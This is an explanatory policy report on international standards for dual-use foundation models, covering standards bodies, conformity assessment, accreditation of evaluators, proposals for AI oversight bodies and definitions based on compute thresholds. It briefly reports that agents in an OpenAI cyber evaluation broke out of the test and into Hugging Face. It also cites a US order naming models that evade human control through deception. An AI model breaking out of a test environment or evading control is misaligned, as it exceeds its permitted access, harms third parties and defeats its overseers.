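# International standards for dual-use foundation models: what they would cover and how evaluators would be assured

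## What an international standard is and how the proposals for AI arose

An international standard for dual-use foundation models would be a published document with common rules for how companies develop and test general AI models capable enough to help with serious harm, such as weapons development or a large cyberattack. Researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed ideas for such standards since 2019. Many of the proposals concern developers, the organisations that train the models. Others concern evaluators, the people who test what a model can do, because a reassuring test result means little if nobody knows whether the tester was competent or free to report a bad one. Both kinds of proposal borrow procedures and terms from the existing standards system, which already covers bicycle helmets, water pipes and factory management.

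### How a standard differs from a law, a guideline and a company policy

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, is its counterpart for electrical technology. They define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The definition comes from their vocabulary, *Standardization and related activities* (2004), which they have since confirmed. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) quote it in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST. Consensus and approval separate a standard from a rule that one firm or ministry writes alone. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) reserves the word "international" for standards whose drafting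 is open to worldwide participation and follows principles agreed by the members of the World Trade Organization, including transparency and impartiality.

Standards are not legally binding on their own, but a legislator can copy a standard into a regulation or refer to it. Following the standard then becomes part of obeying the regulation, as ISO explains, or earns the firm a presumption that it has obeyed. European product law has worked this way since the 1980s, with directives setting broad safety requirements and standards providing the technical solutions. This spares legislators from writing technical requirements themselves, which can add needless costs, according to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The ICC represents businesses, which supply many of the experts who write standards, so its favorable view deserves slightly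 less weight.

A guideline gives advice that readers may choose not to follow. Standards bodies publish guidelines too, and their drafters use "shall" for requirements, which an assessor can find met or unmet, and "should" for recommendations. The AI documents that ISO promotes include a management-system standard and a separate guidance document on risk management.

AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, are company policies. Even where they resemble one another, each developer writes its own and can amend it overnight. Specifications written by industry consortia fall between company policies and formal standards. According to ISO, computing and telecoms firms formed closed groups in the late 1980s and early 1990s to write specifications that would beat rival ones in the market. Many of the groups later opened up, and the market came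 to treat some of their specifications as effectively international standards. AI may be following a similar path. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the adoption of formal AI standards as still the exception, with firms facing a patchwork of faster, unofficial frameworks.

### Why firms follow voluntary standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) classifies standards by the incentives of the firms that adopt them. In some cases, each firm gains when the others follow the same standard. A phone that can call every other phone is worth more than one that can call only phones of the same model, so manufacturers adopt a common standard and no one has to enforce it. Wi-Fi protocols and shipping container dimensions are standards of this type.

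Environmental standards work differently, because a polluter saves money by ignoring them while other people bear the damage. Each firm does better by defecting whatever the rest do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A standard can still spread if compliance brings a benefit that defectors cannot get. Cihon's example is ISO 14001, on environmental management. Certification can cost upwards of $100,000 per facility, yet there were over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, because a certificate improves a firm's reputation with regulators. Cihon adds that ISO 14001 has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. The number of certificates measures adoption and is weak evidence about pollution.

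Most of what a safety standard for dual-use models would require is more like pollution control than Wi-Fi, because a developer that skips a month of testing saves that time, while people outside the company bear most of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. Cihon anticipated this problem, arguing that the further a practice is from an ordinary market transaction, the harder it is to get firms to adopt a standard for it without outside pressure. He thought a standard for safety in basic research was unlikely to emerge without a concerted effort by the AI community.

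### Four kinds of standard

The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* sorts standards by purpose. Four of its categories matter for dual-use models. (A fifth covers interfaces, so that one firm's product works with another's.)

Terminology standards fix the meaning of words. Two laboratories cannot compare results on "autonomy" if they mean different things by it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines terms for AI in general, and drafters of later standards can build on it.

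Process standards set out how an organisation should work. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the roles, procedures and reviews through which a company handles its AI work. A company can meet a process standard and still produce a dangerous model, because the assessor examines the procedures rather than the model.

Measurement standards specify what to count and how. One could cover training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many proposals use training compute to identify the models that need oversight, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that researchers disagree on whether to count only the initial training or also later enhancement and use.

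Performance standards state what a product must achieve and how to test it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, but leaves the maker free to choose the material. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out steel even where steel would work. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention. They also warn that a standard must cover enough of the product to achieve its aim. A standard for a coffee pot's cord that omits the heating element will not ensure that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a standard for how reliably a chatbot refuses dangerous requests would not be enough to prevent misuse if users could download the model and train the refusals away.

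Fort (2024) found in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology, had recently moved on to process, and had much left to do on measurement and performance. Testing guidance has grown since then, and ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI* covers test design and documentation for AI systems in general. The lag is a problem for dual-use models because governments worry about whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which is a question of measurement and performance.

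### Who checks what

Conformity assessment is the general term for checking against a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. The checking of bicycle helmets sold in the European Union is one example.

In its *EU Declaration of Conformity (DoC)* for a helmet called the Bling, LIVALL states on its sole responsibility that the product conforms to the EU regulation on protective equipment, and names the standard it applied, EN 1078.

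A testing laboratory follows a set procedure and reports what it measured, without judging the product as a whole. TÜV Rheinland, a commercial testing company, describes the existing EN 1078 helmet tests as mainly simulated falls under laboratory conditions. A helmet can currently pass without anyone measuring rotation, but the company expects a coming revision to add the rotational forces of an impact.

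A certifier reviews the evidence and attests in writing that the requirements are met. For the Bling, LIVALL used Kiwa, a "notified body", meaning a certifier designated by a government under EU law. Kiwa's certificate carries a number that a buyer or customs officer can look up. ISO writes standards but takes no part in certification, according to its *Conformity assessment* page.

An accreditation body examines the laboratory and the certifier, not the helmet itself. The current definition of accreditation, which ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* reproduces, requires a formal demonstration of a body's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation". The Swiss government's *Accreditation and certification* page and StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* still use shorter wordings that mention only competence. The longer definition is more useful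 for AI because a competent evaluator may still depend on the developer for money and access.

Some products don't need every link. A toy maker must keep test reports and a declaration on file, but *Toy Safety in the EU*, a Luxembourg government brochure from Portail Qualité, says the documents sent to a notified body are needed only if one is "involved".

| Link | For the helmet | What it establishes | Counterpart for a foundation model |
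|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Maker | The maker answers for the claim | The developer's own published safety claims |
| Test | Laboratory | How the product behaves under a set procedure | An evaluation of capabilities or safeguards |
| Certificate | Certifier | The evidence meets the requirements | Available for management systems; premature for the safety of a model |
| Accreditation | Accreditation body | The laboratory and the certifier are fit for the work | Evaluator assurance |

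Evaluator assurance comes at the end of the chain and consists of the checks that give outsiders grounds to trust an evaluator's competence, independence, access and conduct. Parts of it already exist. ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for testing laboratories. *International Standards on AI*, a list from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, includes ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. Testing whether a model will help someone with pathogens is closer to the helmet laboratory's work than to a management-system auditor's, so ISO/IEC 42006 covers related but different work.

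When this chain is applied to AI, outside evaluators do not automatically count as third parties. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a third party as independent of the provider and without a user's interest in the product. An external body that acts for the provider and under its control still performs a first-party assessment, so a contractor that tests a model on the developer's terms could be doing the same. The vocabulary also lists regulators among the second parties, which have a user's interest in the product, and a government institute that tests models might plausibly be one too.

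The other complication is that tests of AI models are not yet reliable. An accreditor can check a helmet laboratory's work against a settled method, whereas small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI institute that evaluations could not yet serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. Accreditation could still show that evaluators work carefully and report honestly, but it could not make up for a test that fails to detect the danger.

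### The proposals from 2019 to 2024

Cihon's report appeared in April 2019, when few people connected AI safety with standards committees. He feared that countries competing for AI companies would weaken their rules one after another, and he saw international standards as an existing institution that could help rivals agree. By publicly committing to a standard, a laboratory can also show competitors something about its safety practices without publishing risky research. ISO and IEC were already drafting AI standards together, as was the engineers' association IEEE separately, but Cihon judged that this work mainly served market efficiency and ethical concerns. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre behind the report, noted that leading developers were not involved in that work.

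Cihon asked developers to build the capacity to take part in standard-setting and researchers to join the standards committees. He also suggested that experts could draft some standards independently and transfer them to a formal body later, and he wanted standards to spread a culture of safety inside laboratories. He considered the objection that standards make an industry more efficient and could therefore speed up the race they are meant to slow. He answered that safety standards and greater trust among developers would counteract this effect, which is reasonable but was untested in 2019.

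By 2023 people from the leading developers had joined the argument. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the 24 people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), along with academics and policy researchers. The paper identified three difficulties with the most capable models: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. Its clearest example of rapid spread was Meta's LLaMa. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them online.

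The group called on policymakers to start lasting processes in which developers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives would write and revise safety standards. Their minimum list had four entries:

- risk assessments that draw on tests for dangerous capabilities and controllability
- scrutiny of models by independent outside experts
- deployment rules that depend on the assessed risk
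- monitoring after release, with a fresh assessment when important new information appears

Cihon had relied on voluntary adoption and whatever pressure existing institutions could add, but Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was probably insufficient. They wanted reporting to regulators and considered penalties and even licences. They also acknowledged that the field lacked a comprehensive set of evaluation methods for putting such standards into practice, which is a large concession because two of the four entries depend directly on evaluation.

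Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) made a second proposal that year, focused on evaluators, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They listed only six publicly known third-party evaluators of large-scale AI risks that September, though they did not claim the list was exhaustive. They criticised poorly allocated effort, barriers to sharing knowledge and too little diversity and independence among evaluators, and warned of a race to the bottom. They proposed a consortium of developers and third-party evaluators that would coordinate and delegate evaluations, deal with accreditation and produce standards from the results. One advantage of such a hub is that it requires fewer arrangements. Six evaluators dealing separately with five developers need thirty arrangements, compared with eleven through a hub. Its weakness is that developers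 would belong to the body that organises their own evaluations.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company would write its own framework. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, and the summit also produced a plan to link national AI safety institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, and its aims included joint research and common testing practice. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Fort urged the institutes to feed their work into formal standards,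 because the institutes have technical staff and government standing and can bring national experts together.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber capability. Testing had already caused harm by then. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, had reported that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. This made it a practical question who is fit to examine these models.

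## Choosing the body that writes the standard

Anyone who wants an international standard for dual-use models must first choose a body to draft it, because that choice determines who votes, how long the work takes and which governments will accept the result. The four candidates are the formal standards bodies, the government institutes that test models, the developers' industry groups, and an international institution that doesn't exist yet. As of late 2026, none of the existing bodies appears to have published a formal international standard for testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities.

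### The formal standards bodies

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Each member country sends one national standards organisation and has one vote. Fort counted 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi later counted 45 participating members and 25 observers.

This membership is the best argument for SC 42. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia take part alongside the US and China, so supporters of a standard that passes there can claim worldwide backing for it. A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages governments to base technical regulations on international standards, though it lets them depart from a standard that would not achieve a legitimate aim.

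SC 42 had published 31 AI standards by August 2024 and was developing 35 more, but few deal with advanced models. Roberts and Ziosi report that the committee is updating its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, to add terms for advanced AI. They list nothing from SC 42 on dangerous capabilities, but their list is not exhaustive and they were looking mainly for work on fairness.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have a stronger position in law. They are writing the standards that support the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act, an incentive that SC 42 cannot offer. But these are European standards, and they will differ somewhat from the international ones. CEN-CENELEC will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, though others proved inadequate for the Act. The European Commission originally requested standards for high-risk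 systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice. Neither SC 42 nor CEN-CENELEC appears to have a work item on testing for dangerous capabilities.

IEEE may be closer, because its project P3419 will set criteria for evaluating large language models. However, Fort does not consider IEEE truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the US. As a UN agency, ITU has the broadest claim to speak for governments, but its AI standards have mostly concerned telecoms networks and fields such as health. Fort also cites criticism that ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some major US companies, left as a result.

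### How ISO approves a standard, and how long it takes

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules that the two organisations share, a standard goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on starting the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five must offer experts | 12 weeks |
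| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Varies |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft, sometimes more than once | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text. The committee can skip this stage if the enquiry vote went well and the text needs no technical changes | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare and issue the text | A few weeks |

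Voting and commenting take at least 40 weeks if no stage is skipped, not counting the time spent drafting. Projects follow a track of 18, 24 or 36 months.

At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Abstentions don't count. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. The draft has 70% support, but it fails because 30% of the votes are negative. It would need 23 votes in favour, because even 8 votes against would be about 27% of the total.

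The one-quarter rule gives minorities a lot of power. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 12 could block a draft. If 15 abstained, 8 could. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain because they participate less in the work, so a fairly small group of active countries could probably stop a contentious standard. The US or China would need other countries' votes to block a draft, but not many.

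AI developers release new models faster than ISO publishes standards. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, as AFP reported, began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If ISO members had approved a project on the day GPT-5 came out, the standard would have been due in February 2027 on the fastest track and August 2028 on the slowest. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI was holding back a newer version, Astra 6.1, because it had not met safety standards in internal testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). ISO committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner.

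How much a standards body's speed matters depends on what the standard contains. A requirement to use a particular set of test questions could be obsolete before the final vote, but a requirement that evaluators record exactly which version of a model they tested would have been as useful for GPT-5 as for Astra.

To save time, an outside organisation can write a specification itself and submit it for ISO/IEC approval as a Publicly Available Specification, and a separate fast-track procedure speeds up other documents. Roberts and Ziosi think both routes are still slow compared with AI development, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process. ISO can also issue technical specifications when experts have not yet reached full consensus, but Roberts and Ziosi expect newer institutions to remain much quicker.

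### What fifty interviews found

Speed was one of four problems that Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, found in 50 semi-structured interviews with experts on AI standards. They sought a mix of people who write standards, people in competing bodies such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use the standards, partly because standards-writers have an interest in winning work for their own institution. Their case study was fairness and bias in large language models.

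The interviewees thought well of the formal bodies' procedures and reputation. They blamed the low adoption of formal AI standards partly on overlapping documents from consortia and government institutes.

Participation was another weakness. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process, which is longer than ISO's fastest track. Another said that large technology companies have well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some of these companies place staff on several national committees, which gives them more influence than the rule of one vote per country suggests. Yet interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent. These companies have no tradition of standards work, and their products function well without it. Attempts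 to include more people also caused problems, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

The remaining problem was a conflict of values. US practice treats it as a possible sign of discrimination when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. One interviewee said that deploying a standard built on that rule would be illegal in the UK. This objection is probably weaker for dual-use models, because countries with very different equality laws can still agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent. They may still disagree about how much help is too much. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case represents every area of AI, and their findings on speed and participation seem more likely to apply to dual-use models than their finding on values.

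One proposal is for formal standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems that a management or process standard can address. "Leading-edge" issues, such as new methods of testing models, would go to faster organisations that write detailed technical specifications. The formal standard would set out the process, and an institute or consortium would supply the tests to use within it.

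Roberts and Ziosi considered bypassing the formal standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force is a precedent, a newer group that succeeded with internet standards after ISO had made little progress. But firms adopt internet protocols, like Wi-Fi, so that their products work with other firms' products, whereas AI safety rules need outside pressure. Formal bodies at least have links to regulators and certifiers, who can supply some of that pressure.

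The division makes sense, but it doesn't neatly separate developers from evaluators. Methods for testing dangerous capabilities are leading-edge, but rules on evaluators' competence, record-keeping and conflicts of interest are much less so, because laboratories in other fields have worked under such rules for decades. SC 42 could reasonably start with those rules before researchers settle how to test a model.

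### Government institutes and their Network

The national AI safety institutes and their counterparts are the obvious candidates for the leading-edge work. They have technical staff and do not depend on document sales. ISO and IEC fund themselves partly through royalties, so most of their standards are behind a paywall. Fort argues that greater involvement by the institutes would make the benefits more widely available.

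The UK's institute has already issued guidance and evaluation tools, and the Network has published a best-practice document on evaluations. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes Singapore's institute as helping to develop evaluation tools and common practices. The published documents can work much like standards, but they have not been through a formal vote.

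In September 2024, Fort proposed three models for the institutes' role. She rated each, in her own judgment, on responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), legitimacy and technical expertise.

| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared testing practices | Outside the group |
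| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents | Negotiating partner |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, interfaces | One national member among many |

In the Seoul model, institutes from eleven allied jurisdictions would agree on standards for themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. Fort expects China might reject the results as illegitimate. To avoid this, her second model would bring China into the negotiations through bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that already drafts domestic AI standards. China might be reluctant to join a group made up mostly of US allies, so she suggests that the US and China could also negotiate alone. She sees American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as the main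 obstacle. Each country has only one seat on SC 42, so under the global model the institutes would advise their national standards organisations or supply experts to SC 42's working groups.

Fort recommends combining the models. Institutes could draft quickly in a small group, then take the text to SC 42 for wider approval. This would require links between the institutes and the ISO/IEC committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that these appear weak, although two non-governmental consortia, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, have formal liaisons with the committees. There was some contact at AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025*, held in London that March. Speakers came from ISO, IEC, ITU, CEN-CENELEC, several institutes and CAICT, and the organisers devoted part of the second day to closer work between the safety and standards communities.

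The case against relying on the institutes is that their mandates depend on politics. Fort noted that most would need new powers and more staff to write standards. The US institute had the clearest standards role in 2024, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new priorities. It remains part of NIST and is industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards. These instructions fit poorly with a plan in which the institutes act as neutral technical experts. CAISI's name may change again. Hürriyet Daily News reported that an order President Trump signed on 29 September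 2026 directs agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", wherever the law permits.

Institutes would also have a conflict of interest in writing rules for evaluators, because they are evaluators themselves. A standards committee with other members could check those rules.

### Industry groups

Developers know their own models best and can pay for testing. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers fund, publishes technical reports on frontier safety, and MLCommons has produced benchmarks for performance and safety. Roberts and Ziosi found such groups more agile than formal standards bodies and closer to the companies whose practices a standard would have to change.

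In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious US-led body that would test advanced models before deployment. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokers. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* describes the proposed body as a public-private partnership with government oversight, industry funding and a staff of independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money to attract the best technical staff and pay for large-scale computing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

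Rivals objected that the three companies would write rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel". *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX each raised concerns with Trump, including that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The administration did not pursue the plan afterwards. These critics all have commercial interests of their own, but they may still be right about who would gain from writing the rules.

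The companies carried on, and by 28 September they were reportedly planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Government oversight was the part of Hassabis's design that best answered the complaint about self-interest, so a version without it would be considerably weaker. The result would also be hard to call an international standard if three American companies controlled the drafting. They could still submit their text to ISO/IEC as a Publicly Available Specification, which would give other countries a vote on it but little part in writing it.

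It is also unclear how much the industry agrees on. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was discussing concrete standards with outside organisations and would share more in the coming months, Scripps News reported.

### A new international institution

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal for governments to take a larger role. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

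- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
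- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and ministers from the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Bahrain. A day later, the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The appeal remained open to other leaders.

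The international AI oversight body proposed by Norway and Finland could do things that no standards body does. ISO can publish a requirement, but it has no inspectors and cannot summon governments when a model turns out to be dangerous. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

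The appeal commits its signatories to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, establishes no agency and specifies no thresholds. The signatories ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. They also ask companies for mandatory testing, although only governments can mandate it. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the US could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and by holding developers liable.

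Spielkamp is right about the delay, but enforcement also needs an agreed way to judge whether a company tested its model properly. A new institution could eventually help provide one. Until then, the same experts would probably have to write the technical content elsewhere.

### Where the main powers stand

The US government prefers voluntary arrangements in which companies take the lead. It lets developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release, but has not published the eligibility rules or the review process, Scripps News reported. The White House accord of 29 September follows the same approach. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have argued for stronger oversight, while the adviser David Sacks has urged Trump to keep regulation to a minimum, according to 정. Two days before the Nordic appeal, Trump vowed not to allow the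 "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

China works through the formal bodies and also drafts its own standards at home. In its July 2025 action plan on AI governance, the government supported roles for ISO, IEC and ITU, and it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same month. Fort describes American concern that China uses its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to promote standards that suit it. Her model of direct negotiation became slightly more plausible in September 2026, when US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, though that is still far from drafting standards together.

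The UK supports standards work through the AI Standards Hub and has one of the strongest testing institutes, but Fort found in 2024 that the institute would need a new or wider mandate to write standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not sign the Nordic appeal. Stanciuc reported that Burnham wants to broker his own global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

The EU relies on its own standards organisations to fill in the details of the AI Act, and its AI Office also sends a representative to SC 42. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the appeal, but France did not. Only five of the eleven Seoul signatories in Fort's first model were among the appeal's first signatories: Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the EU. The later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) refers to collective responsibility.

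These differences make a new institution unlikely to produce a standard soon and weaken the assumption that the Seoul group would agree quickly. They matter less for SC 42, where the US and China already vote on AI standards without having to settle who should govern AI. For now, the most practical route is probably for institutes to draft the technical material and national standards organisations to take the more settled parts to SC 42, beginning with the rules for evaluators.

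## Deciding which models and developers the standard covers

One of the standard's first clauses has to state which models it applies to. If the scope is too narrow, a developer can build a dangerous model outside it. A scope that is too wide makes universities and small firms pay to test models that could not hurt anyone, and it gives countries whose votes are needed to adopt the standard a good reason to oppose it.

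### The 2023 American definition

The best-known definition of a dual-use foundation model comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 3(k) of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has five elements:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, unlike a program that learned only from chess games.
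- The training "generally" used self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, such as the next word, without people labelling examples.
- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

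The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets. The third is evading human control through deception or obfuscation. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, called this last danger "as-yet speculative" in a report on open models. That description is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, although that is not quite the same as deceiving the people running the test.

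A final sentence keeps a model in scope even if the developer adds safeguards against misuse. Without it, a developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then claim the rules no longer applied, so nobody outside the company would check whether the refusals worked.

The definition describes the danger well but would work poorly as a requirement in a standard. An assessor cannot readily judge whether a model meets the terms "easily" and "serious risk", and the definition's only number is vague. Its parameter minimum also excludes small specialised models, some of which people could misuse. The order itself used training compute to decide who had to report to the government. Until officials set better criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

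President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The term is still used in technical guidance, including NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines that quotes the definition in full. A standards committee could still use the definition, since its wording doesn't depend on the order being in force.

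### Other definitions in use

The EU's AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer must supply the evidence, its obligations continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold.

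The European test compares a model with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as those improve. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 might no longer count among the most advanced in 2029, although it would be just as useful to a terrorist. A fixed level of danger is the better test for dual-use risks. The European concept of systemic risk is also broader than dual-use risk, since it includes harm to fundamental rights.

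US state laws tend to use the term "frontier model". California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies it to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they have been found dangerous. A newer federal order, discussed below, uses capability alone to decide which models it covers.

| Text | Term | What brings a model into scope | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Dual-use foundation model | Breadth, size and performance at dangerous tasks | Tens of billions of parameters; reporting above 10^26 operations |
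| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Capabilities level with the most advanced models, or designation | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | Training compute | Above 10^26 operations |
| US order 14409 (2026) | Covered frontier model | Cyber capability | Classified |

### Drawing the line by training compute

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), then multiplying the result by about 6. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change.

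Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American texts. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

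The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before training starts whether their model will cross it, because they must reserve the chips in advance. The Commission asks developers to estimate the compute before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Outsiders can also check the calculation without access to the model.

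But compute is only a proxy for danger. The Commission calls it imperfect, and NIST describes its relationship to misuse risk as uncertain. Model design alone can greatly change the compute figure, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

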